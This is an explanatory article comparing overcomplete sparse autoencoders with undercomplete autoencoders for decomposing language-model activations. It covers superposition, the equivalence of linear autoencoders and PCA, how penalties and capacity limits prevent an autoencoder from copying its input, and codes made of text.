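# Overcomplete sparse autoencoders and undercomplete autoencoders for decomposing neural network activations

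## Autoencoders, activations and code size

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input by way of an internal vector called the code. People build autoencoders for the code, which can be a very useful description of the data. An undercomplete autoencoder compresses the input into a code with fewer numbers than the input has. An overcomplete autoencoder's code has more numbers than the input. Since about 2023, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which means explaining what a neural network does by analyzing its internal computations, have relied heavily on an overcomplete design called the sparse autoencoder. Its code is long, but almost all the entries are zero for any one input. Researchers hope that each non-zero entry marks something a language model has detected about its text, such as that it is in Arabic or is a citation in a scientific paper. *Position*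 (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the meanings found in early work on a small model.

### Encoder, decoder and reconstruction

The textbook chapter *Autoencoders* divides the network into two functions. The encoder f turns an input x into a code, z = f(x). The decoder g turns the code back into a reconstruction, x̂ = g(z). Here x is a list of d numbers and z a list of m numbers. Training adjusts both functions together to make this quantity small:

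E‖x − x̂‖²

The bars stand for the length of a vector and E for the average over the training inputs, so this is the average squared distance between an input and its reconstruction. For x = (3, 1) and x̂ = (2, 1.5), the squared distance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The training inputs need no labels, because each input is its own target.

One coordinate of the code is a latent. In sparse autoencoders the decoder is usually about as simple as a decoder can be. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic study of a small language model, rebuild the input as a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of directions:

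x̂ = b + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ

Each latent has its own direction vᵢ, and its value zᵢ sets how much of that direction goes into the sum. The set of directions is called the dictionary.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and L0 come up constantly in this literature. FVU is the average squared error divided by the variance of the input. If the inputs have a total variance of 200 and the average squared error is 30, the FVU is 0.15. A perfect copy has an FVU of 0, and a decoder that ignored the code and always produced the average input would have an FVU of 1. L0 is the average number of latents that are non-zero for one input. If three inputs activate 40, 50 and 60 latents, L0 is 50, regardless of the size of the code. Neither number measures whether the latents mean anything. Bricken and colleagues looked for an easily measured score that would show whether their autoencoder was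 working, and found none that satisfied them.

### Activations, and the trouble with single neurons

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each of its layers it computes a vector of d numbers for each token. That vector is an activation, and it is the x that the autoencoder has to rebuild. A common place to take it from is the residual stream, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define as a running sum. A token enters as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up for it. Each layer then adds the outputs of two blocks: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. In symbols,

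rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + (attention output)ᵢ + (MLP output)ᵢ

with r₀ the embedding. The activation after layer 10 therefore holds the embedding plus everything that ten layers have written on top of it, all in the same d numbers. In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI, d is 1,600.

There is little reason to expect the individual numbers in a residual stream vector to be interpretable on their own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the argument for word embeddings, and it also applies here. If we multiply every vector by an invertible matrix and change the next weights to undo the multiplication, the model computes the same function with different numbers in its vectors, so the individual axes are not special. The axes are special for the hidden units inside an MLP, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. Elhage and colleagues reserve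 the word "neuron" for these units. One could at least hope that each neuron responds to one recognisable thing.

Many neurons appear to respond to more than one concept. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Its activation alone reveals very little about the input, since any of the four could be the cause. This neuron was not an isolated case, at least by the methods of the time. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, in which the explanations captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 neurons.

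### The superposition hypothesis

The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In this literature, a feature is a property that the studied model itself represents, by hypothesis as a direction in activation space. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for a great many that are almost perpendicular. The feature directions therefore cannot all be perpendicular, so a reading along one also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

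A space can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features are sparse enough that they rarely occur together. For example, five features can have directions spaced 72 degrees apart in two dimensions. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1, and the reading along each neighbouring direction is a false 0.31. A threshold slightly above 0.31 removes both false readings and keeps the true one, somewhat reduced. But if features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, their sum points exactly along feature 2, with length 0.62. The threshold then removes both active features and leaves feature 2, which is inactive. Such errors are rare if each feature is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, because only about one in fifty of the inputs with any active feature have two or more.

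Elhage and colleagues showed that training produces such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to compress 20 features of varying importance into 5 dimensions and then recover all 20. A linear network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, much as principal component analysis would. A network with a ReLU at the output (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) did the same when the features were dense. As the researchers made the features sparser, this network began to store more than five by making them overlap, at first in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions.

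Opposite pairs, the easiest case to follow, store two features in one dimension as the difference x₁ − x₂. As long as both features are not on at once, a positive value means the first is on and a negative value means the second is, so two ReLUs can separate them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that as the two features become sparser, the fraction of variance a ReLU decoder leaves unexplained goes to zero, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

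If real language models also represent more features than their activations have dimensions, d, then a method that offers d directions or fewer cannot give each feature its own direction. This is why researchers look for dictionaries with more directions than dimensions.

Toy models show that superposition is possible and fairly natural, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) add in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that most studies have assumed features that are uncorrelated as well as sparse. The calculation above also assumes uncorrelated features, so the one-in-fifty figure would be wrong if features 1 and 3 usually occurred together.

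Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence of superposition than they seem. Shi and colleagues point out that rotation alone can produce them. Two features at right angles to each other, but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, will each activate both neurons, even though two dimensions can represent two features without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a different example, with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive, equally common features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the model's average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is about 0.7, so training will favour a polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

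In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to propose the superposition account, argued against it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he labels a working hypothesis. From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main function, and that most apparent mixtures are a neuron extending to related concepts. On GPT-2 XL he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, compared with 1.7% of all its neurons in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Some of that rise must come from changes in the tools and in what counts as one meaning. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against comparing the 1.7% and 90% figures directly.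 Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports.

Three other papers from 2026 also find neurons easier to interpret than previously thought, using different methods. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to the essay that is also from Goodfire and co-authored by Cammarata, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trace which circuits each neuron takes part in. They conclude that most neurons have a single role or one that clearly dominates, though some are polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine what a neuron adds to the model's output and find that it adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still mean different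 things on different occasions. Months before the essay appeared, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B could make verbs agree with their subjects almost perfectly, a set as small as those they could build from sparse autoencoder latents.

All this weakens the case for replacing MLP neurons with a dictionary, but it does much less to weaken the case for using one in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and each writes into the stream along one fixed direction. Even if every neuron had a single clear meaning, the stream has only 1,600 dimensions, so it would have to carry more features than dimensions unless nearly all of those meanings were duplicates. Readable neurons might supply a better dictionary than a sparse autoencoder does, but that dictionary would still be overcomplete.

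### Two senses of "too few latents"

An autoencoder with m latents and d input dimensions is undercomplete if m < d and overcomplete if m > d. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of many sizes on the same 512 neurons, from 512 latents, which is neither undercomplete nor overcomplete, to 131,072, which is overcomplete by a factor of 256. They did most of their detailed work on a dictionary with 4,096 latents.

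The number of latents, m, can also be compared with n, the number of features the model really has. People often confuse this with comparing m to the input dimension. Suppose, for illustration, that a layer of 512 neurons carries 20,000 features. A dictionary of 4,096 latents is then eight times overcomplete, but it still has almost 16,000 fewer latents than there are features. Conversely, if the layer carried only 30 features, a dictionary of 100 latents would be undercomplete but larger than necessary. So "this autoencoder has too few latents" may mean that its code is narrower than its input, or that it has fewer latents than there are features to find, and neither implies the other.

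The second comparison is the one that matters for interpreting a model, but nobody can make it because n is unknown. n may not even be a definite number. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature and did not commit firmly to any of them. Cammarata describes image models in which a small network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for specific cars. Whether "car" is one feature or twenty seems to depend on how finely the network, or the observer, distinguishes between cars.

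The two kinds of autoencoder also have different origins. Autoencoders date from the 1980s and were traditionally used to reduce the dimension of data and learn features for other tasks, often with the narrow code as the goal. Sparse overcomplete codes came out of research on vision, including Bruno Olshausen and David Field's work in the 1990s on describing natural images with a few active elements from a large set. Peng and colleagues note that when researchers later trained sparse autoencoders directly on images, the latents corresponded to recognisable parts such as edges. The reasoning was that a collection of images may contain a vast number of different things while any one image contains only a few, so the code should be long and mostly zeros.

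A code narrower than the input x forces an autoencoder to leave something out. With a wider code, the autoencoder could copy every number in x and reach an FVU of 0 without revealing anything about the model. A wider code therefore needs some limit other than its width.

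## What an undercomplete autoencoder learns

When the encoder and decoder of an undercomplete autoencoder are both linear, we can calculate exactly what it leaves out. It keeps the directions along which the inputs vary most and drops the rest, as principal component analysis (PCA) does. PCA finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to that one, and so on. These are the principal directions of the data.

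### Why a linear autoencoder arrives at PCA

Subtract the average input from every input and put the results side by side as the columns of a matrix X. A linear encoder is a matrix W₁ with m rows and d columns, and a linear decoder is a matrix W₂ with d rows and m columns. An input x then has the code W₁x and the reconstruction W₂W₁x, and training minimizes

‖X − W₂W₁X‖²

which is the squared error added up over all the inputs.

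Each reconstruction is a weighted sum of the m columns of W₂, so all the reconstructions lie in one flat space of at most m dimensions. In matrix terms, W₂W₁X has rank m at most. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, get the best solution from the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936, which gives the closest matrix of limited rank to any matrix X. First factor X into UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. The columns of U are the principal directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds a size for each of them, from largest to smallest. The closest matrix of rank m keeps the m largest sizes and sets the others to zero. Projecting every input perpendicularly onto the first m principal directions produces exactly this matrix:

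UₘΣₘVₘᵀ = UₘUₘᵀX

where Uₘ is the first m columns of U. A linear autoencoder can carry out the projection with W₁ = Uₘᵀ and W₂ = Uₘ. No other weights can beat it, because they too can only produce matrices of rank m or less.

For example, suppose the inputs have three dimensions, with variances of 9, 3 and 1 along the principal directions, for a total of 13. Two latents can keep the first two directions, which leaves an error of 1 and an FVU of 1/13, or 7.7%. No other plane does better. A plane captures a variance of 9p₁ + 3p₂ + p₃, where pᵢ is the share of principal direction i that lies in the plane. No share can exceed 1, and the three shares add up to 2 because the plane has two dimensions, so the most a plane can capture is 9 + 3 = 12.

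There are three ways to keep two of the three principal directions, and they leave errors of 1, 3 and 9. The gradient of the loss is zero at all three, but Baldi and Hornik (1989) proved in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* that only the one with error 1 is a minimum. The other two are saddle points, where some small change in the weights still lowers the error. Baldi and Hornik's main proof assumes that the training data vary in every direction.

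Making the encoder non-linear does not reduce the error further if the decoder stays linear. Bourlard and Kamp (1988), in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, called the hidden units' non-linearities "useless" for this task. By the rank argument, the reconstructions still lie in a flat space of m dimensions, and the best reconstruction within a flat space is the perpendicular projection. The same limit applies to a sparse autoencoder with a linear decoder if it has fewer latents than input dimensions.

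A non-linear encoder can still change which direction a latent learns. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) studies artificial data with two hidden directions, u and v. Each input contains an amount a of u, an amount b of v, and random noise. The data are rescaled so that v has no more variance than the noise, and a and b are uncorrelated but dependent, as when b is large whenever a is far from zero in either direction. PCA uses only variances and correlations, so it finds u and misses v. An autoencoder with a single latent and a suitable non-linearity can learn a weight vector partly aligned with both u and v, although its error on new data is higher than the linear autoencoder's. A ReLU can find v if b depends on the square of a, but not if the dependence first appears in the cube,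 while tanh (a smooth S-shaped function) can find v in the second case but not the first.

### Why single latents are arbitrary

The loss depends on W₁ and W₂ only through their product. If we take any invertible m × m matrix G and replace W₁ by GW₁ and W₂ by W₂G⁻¹, the product stays the same:

(W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁) = W₂W₁

Suppose two latents start at the PCA solution, so that latent 1 gives an input's position along the first principal direction, u₁, and latent 2 gives its position along the second, u₂. Let G have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). An input at 2u₁ + u₂ had the code (2, 1), and its new code is (5, 3). The new decoder directions are u₁ − u₂ and −u₁ + 2u₂, so the reconstruction is

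5(u₁ − u₂) + 3(−u₁ + 2u₂) = 2u₁ + u₂

which is what it was before.

The original two latents are uncorrelated, with variances of 9 and 3. The new two have a correlation of 0.97, so they are almost copies of each other. The two autoencoders reconstruct every input identically, but someone who studied which inputs make latent 1 large could reach quite different conclusions about them.

Training therefore identifies the subspace that u₁ and u₂ span, but not any axes within it. Baldi and Hornik expected the G that training reaches to look rather random, and thought this was the main reason earlier simulations had not revealed the connection with PCA. In those simulations the hidden units seemed to contribute equally to the reconstruction, whereas with PCA the first unit would have contributed most of it.

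Tying the weights of the encoder and decoder, so that W₁ is the transpose of W₂, removes only part of the freedom in choosing the axes. According to *σ-PCA* (2023), any set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans the PCA subspace then reaches the minimum, so the axes can still be rotated freely within that subspace.

### What penalties on the weights add

People often add an L2 penalty, λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²), to the loss to discourage large weights. In the example, the squared weights of the PCA solution sum to 4 across both matrices. Applying G raises the sum to 14, which increases the penalty, whereas a rotation would leave the sum at 4. Kunin and colleagues proved that, with this penalty, the optimal weights can vary only by rotations and reflections.

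The same penalty makes the principal directions recoverable, because it shrinks the reconstruction by a different amount along each one. If λ is 1 and the loss is the average squared error, the autoencoder reproduces 1 − 1/9 = 89% of an input's position along u₁ and 1 − 1/3 = 67% of its position along u₂. Because these factors differ, a singular value decomposition of the decoder can recover u₁ and u₂, even though each latent may still be a rotated mixture of them. The shrinkage raises the FVU from 7.7% to 11.1%, and any direction with a variance below λ disappears from the reconstruction.

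Kunin and colleagues came to this result through a mistaken 2018 paper by Plaut, which reported that the principal directions could be recovered from a trained decoder. This surprised them because G should have made it impossible. They looked at the code and found that it used an L2 penalty. In the correspondence that followed, the paper's theorem turned out to be wrong.

In *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) gave each latent a different penalty so that each would learn one principal direction. At the minimum, the latent with the lowest penalty encodes the direction with the most variance, the next lowest encodes the second, and so on. Gradient descent finds the right subspace quickly but takes a very long time to rotate the axes into place. Rotating them hardly changes the loss, so the gradient for the rotation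 is tiny.

The researchers also analysed a version of nested dropout, which cuts the code off after a randomly chosen latent so that the early latents have to carry the most variance. Near its solution, the steepest curvature of the loss is at least 8(m − 1)² times the shallowest, where m is the number of latents. This ratio is at least 2,888 for 20 latents and 78,408 for 100, and gradient descent slows down as it grows. On artificial data with 1,000 dimensions, both methods failed to align the larger codes within 50,000 passes through the data. A modified update rule that rotates the code directly was much faster.

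The reconstruction error barely reflects this delay, since it is already close to its minimum while the axes are still wrong. A low FVU is therefore no evidence that the latents have settled on particular directions, even when the correct ones are known. According to *PCAE* (2026), the schemes that recover individual principal directions also do not extend to non-linear autoencoders.

### When training misses the PCA optimum

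The guarantee against bad local minima covers an encoder and a decoder with separate weights. *A Prism Hierarchy of Learning Regimes in Large Linear Autoencoders* (Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky, June 2026) showed that training with tied weights can get stuck without reaching the PCA solution. For this to happen, the code must be much narrower than the input, the initial weights must be large, and the training data must have zero variance in many directions.

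A tied autoencoder with one latent multiplies the part of the input along the latent's weight vector by s, the vector's squared length. The correct value of s is 1. If s = 3, the squared error along the vector is (3 − 1)² = 4 times the input's squared size there. If the latent output nothing, the error would just equal that squared size. So when s is above 2, the latent increases the error wherever the data vary along its vector. Gradient descent then shortens the vector and turns it towards directions in which the data don't vary. If the vector turns completely into such directions before s falls to 2, the gradient vanishes and the latent remains useless.

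Let s now be the initial squared length and f the fraction of input directions with no variance in the training data. Golikov and colleagues found that training ends in the trap when s is above 2 and

s²f² / (s − 1) > 4

With s = 10, the trap occurs only if f exceeds 0.6. For random Gaussian data, that means the number of training inputs is less than 40% of the number of dimensions. With s = 4, f has to exceed 0.87. The trap does not occur if s starts at 2 or below, or if the data vary in every direction.

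This result applies in the limit where the dimensions and the number of inputs all go to infinity, and the convergence theorems cover only fixed training times. Experiments on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset agreed well with the predictions. The trap should be easy to avoid with language models, because a researcher can usually collect far more tokens than an activation has dimensions, and can start with small weights.

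### Curved surfaces in place of flat ones

With non-linear layers in the decoder, m latents can describe a curved m-dimensional surface instead of only a flat one. If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, PCA with one direction flattens the circle onto a line and leaves half of the variance unexplained. A decoder that computes (cos z, sin z) can rebuild every point from one number z, the angle. However, the angle has to jump from 360 degrees back to 0 somewhere on the circle, and a continuous encoder will make errors near that jump.

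Autoencoders with many non-linear layers were very difficult to train until Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006), in *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*, found a good way to initialize them. They first trained each layer in turn as a simple statistical model of the previous layer's output, then trained the whole network to reconstruct its inputs. One test used 784-pixel images of curves, each generated from six numbers. The encoder narrowed from 784 pixels through layers of 400, 200, 100, 50 and 25 units to a six-unit code. Without the layer-by-layer stage, the network output the average image for every input. The network trained in both stages had an average squared error of 1.44 per image, compared with 5.90 for PCA even with 18 directions.

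On handwritten digits, with a code of 30 numbers per image, the autoencoder's error was 3.00, compared with 13.87 for PCA. The gain on faces was much smaller, 126 compared with 135, although the researchers note that squared pixel error does not fully capture the extra fine detail the autoencoder recovered. On the curves, a deep network did only slightly better than a shallower one of about the same size after layer-by-layer pretraining of both. The first hidden layer of the digit network had 1,000 units, more than the 784 pixels in each image, but the network is still undercomplete because only the code has to be narrow.

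### Why a good code can be unreadable

Non-linear layers make the latents more ambiguous. If the encoder outputs (z₁, z₂ + z₁²) instead of (z₁, z₂), a flexible decoder can subtract z₁² and produce the same reconstruction. The same is true of any change to the code that the encoder can make and the decoder can undo. Reconstruction error can therefore be the same for a code with one recognisable property per latent and a code that mixes those properties together.

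PCA does give definite axes, because it requires them to be perpendicular and ranks them by variance, but these need not match the model's features either. Suppose a model represents two independent features as unit vectors a and b, 53 degrees apart, and the strength of each has a variance of 1. PCA returns one axis along a + b, with a variance of 1.6, and another along a − b, with a variance of 0.4. The first responds to both features and the second to the difference between them, so neither axis matches a feature. If a and b were perpendicular, the variance would be the same in every direction of their plane and PCA's choice of axes would be arbitrary. The example has no superposition, since there are only two features in two dimensions, but PCA still fails to find them because variance is the wrong criterion.

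### What narrow codes are good for

None of this matters much if the aim is compression. A code of 100 latents for an activation of GPT-2 XL is 16 times shorter than the activation, and the decoder only has to be stored once. Short codes also help with search. Hinton and Salakhutdinov represented each newsgroup post by its counts of 2,000 common words, then reduced those counts to ten numbers. Searching by these codes found posts on the same topic much more accurately than a standard retrieval method based on PCA.

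Narrow codes also remove noise. If noise is equally strong in all 1,600 directions, projecting onto 100 of them removes 15/16 of it, along with any signal that lies outside those 100. Training the autoencoder to reconstruct clean inputs from noisy ones works better. The formulas that Kunin and colleagues give for the linear case imply that the best autoencoder multiplies the component along each direction it keeps by the signal variance divided by the sum of the signal and noise variances. With a noise variance of 1, the factors in the earlier example are 0.9 for u₁ and 0.75 for u₂. The autoencoder shrinks the u₂ component more because noise makes up a larger share of the variance in that direction.

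Another use is to find the dominant subspace, the few dimensions that hold most of the variance. However, a feature can matter to a model's computation without adding much variance. A feature that is on for a fraction p of inputs, with strength s, has a variance of p(1 − p)s². A feature that is on half the time with strength 1 therefore has a variance of 0.25, while one that is on once in a thousand inputs with strength 10 has a variance of about 0.1. If their directions are perpendicular, a code with room for only one of them will drop the rare feature, even though it is ten times as strong when it occurs. Rare features are also the ones that superposition would allow a model to represent in large numbers.

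Even when a narrow code loses no information, it has too few latents to list every feature. Each latent has one decoder direction, so m latents can list at most m features, or 2m if we count positive and negative values separately. PCA can't add more latents within the same subspace, because its directions must be perpendicular and no more perpendicular directions fit there.

If the plane in the earlier example, with its five features spaced 72 degrees apart, lies inside a much larger activation space, two PCA latents reconstruct every input perfectly, with an FVU of 0. As long as the features rarely occur together, one could work out from the two latent values which feature is active. But the dictionary contains only two directions, and if the five features are equally common and equally strong, those directions are arbitrary because the variance is the same in every direction in the plane.

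## Whether an autoencoder needs a narrow code

A linear autoencoder with at least as many latents as input dimensions can reach zero error by copying its input. With two input dimensions and three latents, for example, the encoder can output (x₁, x₂, 0) and the decoder can ignore the third number. The product of the decoder and encoder matrices, W₂W₁, can then equal the identity matrix. This is impossible with fewer latents than input dimensions (m < d) because the product's rank is too low. The copying weights do not depend on the data, so they would reconstruct random noise as accurately as a language model's activations, and the latents would just be the original input coordinates.

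An autoencoder with a ReLU in its encoder can still copy its input. Any number x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so a code with two latents per input dimension can hold the positive and negative parts separately. For example, the input (3, −1) gets the code (3, 0, 0, 1). Half of that code is zero, but it still has one active latent for each input dimension.

Gradient descent does find the copy in the linear case. Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*, merge the encoder and decoder into a single d × d matrix A that starts at zero. After t steps of size γ,

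A = I − (I − γS)ᵗ

where I is the identity matrix and S is the sum of xxᵀ over the training inputs. If S has size λ along some principal direction, the reconstruction is still missing a share (1 − γλ)ᵗ of the input in that direction. With sizes of 9, 3 and 1 and γ = 0.1, ten steps leave almost nothing missing in the first direction, 3% in the second and 35% in the third. After 50 steps only 0.5% is missing in the third. Directions in which the training data never vary stay at zero, so A ends up as the projection onto the space that the data span. Once the data span all d dimensions, as a language model's activations normally would, that projection is the identity.

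### Limiting what the code can carry

People usually want a narrow code to stop the autoencoder from simply copying its input. Ranzato, Boureau and colleagues argued in *A Unified Energy-Based Framework for Unsupervised Learning* (2007) that narrowness is only one way to do this. They treat the reconstruction error as a function of every possible input, including inputs that never occur in the data. Training lowers the error at the training inputs, and nothing in the loss raises it elsewhere. If every input has a code from which the decoder can rebuild it, the error can fall to zero everywhere, in which case it no longer distinguishes the data from other inputs.

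One remedy is to add a term to the loss that raises the error at points away from the data. Probabilistic models do this, but a space with many dimensions contains far too many such points to check them all. The other remedy is to limit the codes. If the code can take only 20 values (at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits), as in k-means clustering with 20 clusters, the decoder can output only 20 points, so at most 20 points can have zero error. Training will put them near the data, and the error elsewhere stays high without an extra term.

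Ranzato and colleagues list three ways to limit how much information a code can carry: give it few possible values, give it fewer dimensions than the input, or force most of its entries to be zero. All three are capacity limits, and the second is a coding bottleneck.

They tested the argument on 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane, where the error can be drawn as a map.

| Method | Latents | Where the error is low |
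|---|---|---|
| PCA | 1 | Along a straight line |
| PCA | 2 | Everywhere |
| Narrow autoencoder with extra layers of 100 units | 1 | Slightly better than PCA's line |
| Same, with a wider code | 2 | Everywhere |
| Wide autoencoder (2-20-2) | 20 | Everywhere, or nearly |
| Wide autoencoder with a sparse code | 20 | In a groove along the spiral |

One latent should be enough here, because it could record the distance along the spiral. The narrow code prevented copying, but the autoencoder did not learn to record this distance and did not fit the data well. Ranzato and colleagues attribute this failure to the difficulty of training deep autoencoders by gradient descent.

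The sparse autoencoder used a threshold that adjusted itself so that each latent switched on for only a small share of the inputs. Because a latent below its threshold passes back almost no gradient, the researchers also had to change the training. For each input, they first adjusted the code to lower the reconstruction error while keeping the code close to the encoder's output, then updated the weights. The experiment shows that an autoencoder with a wide code need not copy its input, but it doesn't isolate sparsity as the reason, since the training changed too. The researchers also warn against drawing strong conclusions from a two-dimensional problem.

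Better evidence that a sparse wide code can learn something about its data came from training on 100,000 small patches of photographs. The code had 200 latents, enough to copy all 144 pixels in a patch, but the latents instead learned short edge-like patterns at different positions, angles and scales.

*Sparse Feature Learning for Deep Belief Networks*, a second paper from 2007, by Ranzato, Boureau and LeCun, compared codes by the number of bits they use. They trained PCA and a sparse autoencoder, each with 200 latents, on 20,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They rounded every latent to one of 5 or 256 evenly spaced levels, estimated the bits from how often each level occurred, and rebuilt the digits from the rounded codes. The codes can use at most about 2 bits per pixel with 256 levels (8 bits per latent) and about 0.6 bits per pixel with 5 levels.

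PCA had the lowest error with 256 levels and the highest with 5. The sparse code seemed to give the best trade-off between error and bits, and the codes with the best trade-off also worked best as inputs to a digit classifier. The method may be a bit unfair to PCA because it uses one set of levels and one pooled estimate for all 200 latents, even though PCA's first latents vary far more than its last. Both codes were undercomplete, since an MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so the result is evidence for sparsity but not for wide codes.

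### How many bits a sparse code holds

If exactly k of m latents are active, it takes up to

log₂ C(m, k)

bits to say which ones, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. For 2 of 8 latents there are 28 choices, or 4.8 bits. If each of the eight could be on or off freely, there would be 256 patterns, or 8 bits.

The gap is much larger at realistic sizes. Specifying which 32 of 4,096 latents are active takes about 266 bits, compared with 4,096 bits if every latent could be on or off independently. Making a sparse code much wider adds little information, since doubling the dictionary to 8,192 latents adds only about 32 bits, one for each active latent.

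The values of the active latents also carry information. If we store each of the 32 values with 8 bits, they add 256 bits, for a total of 522. A dense code with the same precision would need about 65 latents to hold that many bits. By this count, a sparse code with 4,096 latents can carry less information than an undercomplete code with 100.

The count depends on the precision, however, and real numbers have no natural precision. In principle, a single real number could encode an entire activation in its digits. A narrow or sparse code strictly limits information only if something also limits the precision, such as noise or an encoder and decoder too simple to use the extra digits. In the spiral experiment, Ranzato and colleagues measured 0.14 bits per latent, which is what an on-off latent has if it is on for 2% of inputs. Twenty such latents carry at most 2.8 bits, equivalent to about seven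 equally likely codes. Seven points would not make a smooth groove, so the latents' exact values probably carried information that this count leaves out.

Geometrically, with a linear decoder, the reconstructions that use a given set of k latents lie in a flat region of at most k dimensions. PCA has one such region for all inputs, whereas a sparse code has a different one for every choice of k latents. If k is below d, these regions together have zero volume in d-dimensional space, so the autoencoder cannot copy every input exactly.

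A sparse autoencoder may come close to copying its input if its dictionary is large enough. Suppose that inputs lie in a plane and only one latent can be active at a time. With eight evenly spaced directions, the worst-placed input is 22.5 degrees from the nearest direction, and the reconstruction misses 15% of its squared length. With 100 directions, it misses at most 0.1%. The number of directions needed to cover a space this finely grows exponentially with its dimension, so this is not a realistic way to copy a language model's activations. However, a fixed L0 (the number of active latents) limits reconstruction less in a larger dictionary.

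### Noise, insensitive latents and extra linear layers

Copying does not work for a denoising autoencoder, which has to rebuild clean inputs from noisy ones, because the copy would include the noise. If the code in the earlier denoising example has three latents, its width imposes no limit, and copying has an average squared error of 3. The best linear autoencoder shrinks each direction as before, with a factor of 0.5 for the third direction, and reduces the error to 2.15. To find these factors, it has to learn how much the data vary in each direction.

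*Learning invariant features through local space contraction* (Rifai, Muller and colleagues, 2011) describes the contractive autoencoder, whose loss includes a penalty on the encoder's sensitivity to its input. The penalty is the sum of the squared derivatives of every latent with respect to every input dimension. By itself, it would make the code constant. The reconstruction error counteracts it, but only for the kinds of change that occur in the training data, so the latents respond to those and ignore most others.

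The methods overlap. Rifai and colleagues show that adding a little Gaussian noise to the input is roughly equivalent to penalizing the reconstruction's sensitivity to the input. They also note that sparse codes tend to be insensitive to the input, because a sigmoid is nearly flat where its output is close to zero.

If the encoder halves every latent and the decoder doubles every direction, penalties of this kind fall but the reconstruction stays the same. Rifai and colleagues prevent this by making the encoder and decoder share their weights. Ranzato and colleagues do the same for their sparsity penalty, since otherwise the latents can shrink towards zero while the decoder's weights grow without bound.

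Noise can also go into the code. A variational autoencoder adds noise to the latents, which makes nearby codes harder to distinguish. It also limits how widely the latents can spread, so the encoder can't offset the noise by making them larger. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025), which describes a system for finding anomalous images, uses dropout between the encoder and decoder. Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero during training, so the decoder has to compensate for the missing values.

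Jing, Zbontar and LeCun (2020), in *Implicit Rank-Minimizing Autoencoder*, found a less obvious limit. They put several square matrices between the encoder and the decoder and trained them with the rest of the network. The product of these matrices is a single matrix that the encoder's last layer can absorb, so they don't change what the autoencoder can compute. But gradient descent on a chain of matrices tends towards low-rank solutions.

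They tried this with a 32-latent code on images of a single square or circle, which vary in seven ways: three for colour, two for position, one for size and one for shape. With two extra matrices, the codes varied in close to seven dimensions and the reconstructions were still excellent. L1 and L2 penalties on the code left many more dimensions in use. The effect weakened when they froze the extra matrices at their random starting values, and it disappeared when they put non-linear functions between them. So the limit comes from the way training proceeds, rather than from the loss or the width of the code.

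### Codes made of text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) uses English text as the code instead of a list of numbers. One language model writes a description of an activation, and a second turns the description back into an activation. The second model learns by ordinary regression, and the first learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller reconstruction error.

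The code's capacity is limited here because it is made of discrete tokens. A description of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most 1,661 bits, and readable English carries far fewer. The autoencoders in the paper leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

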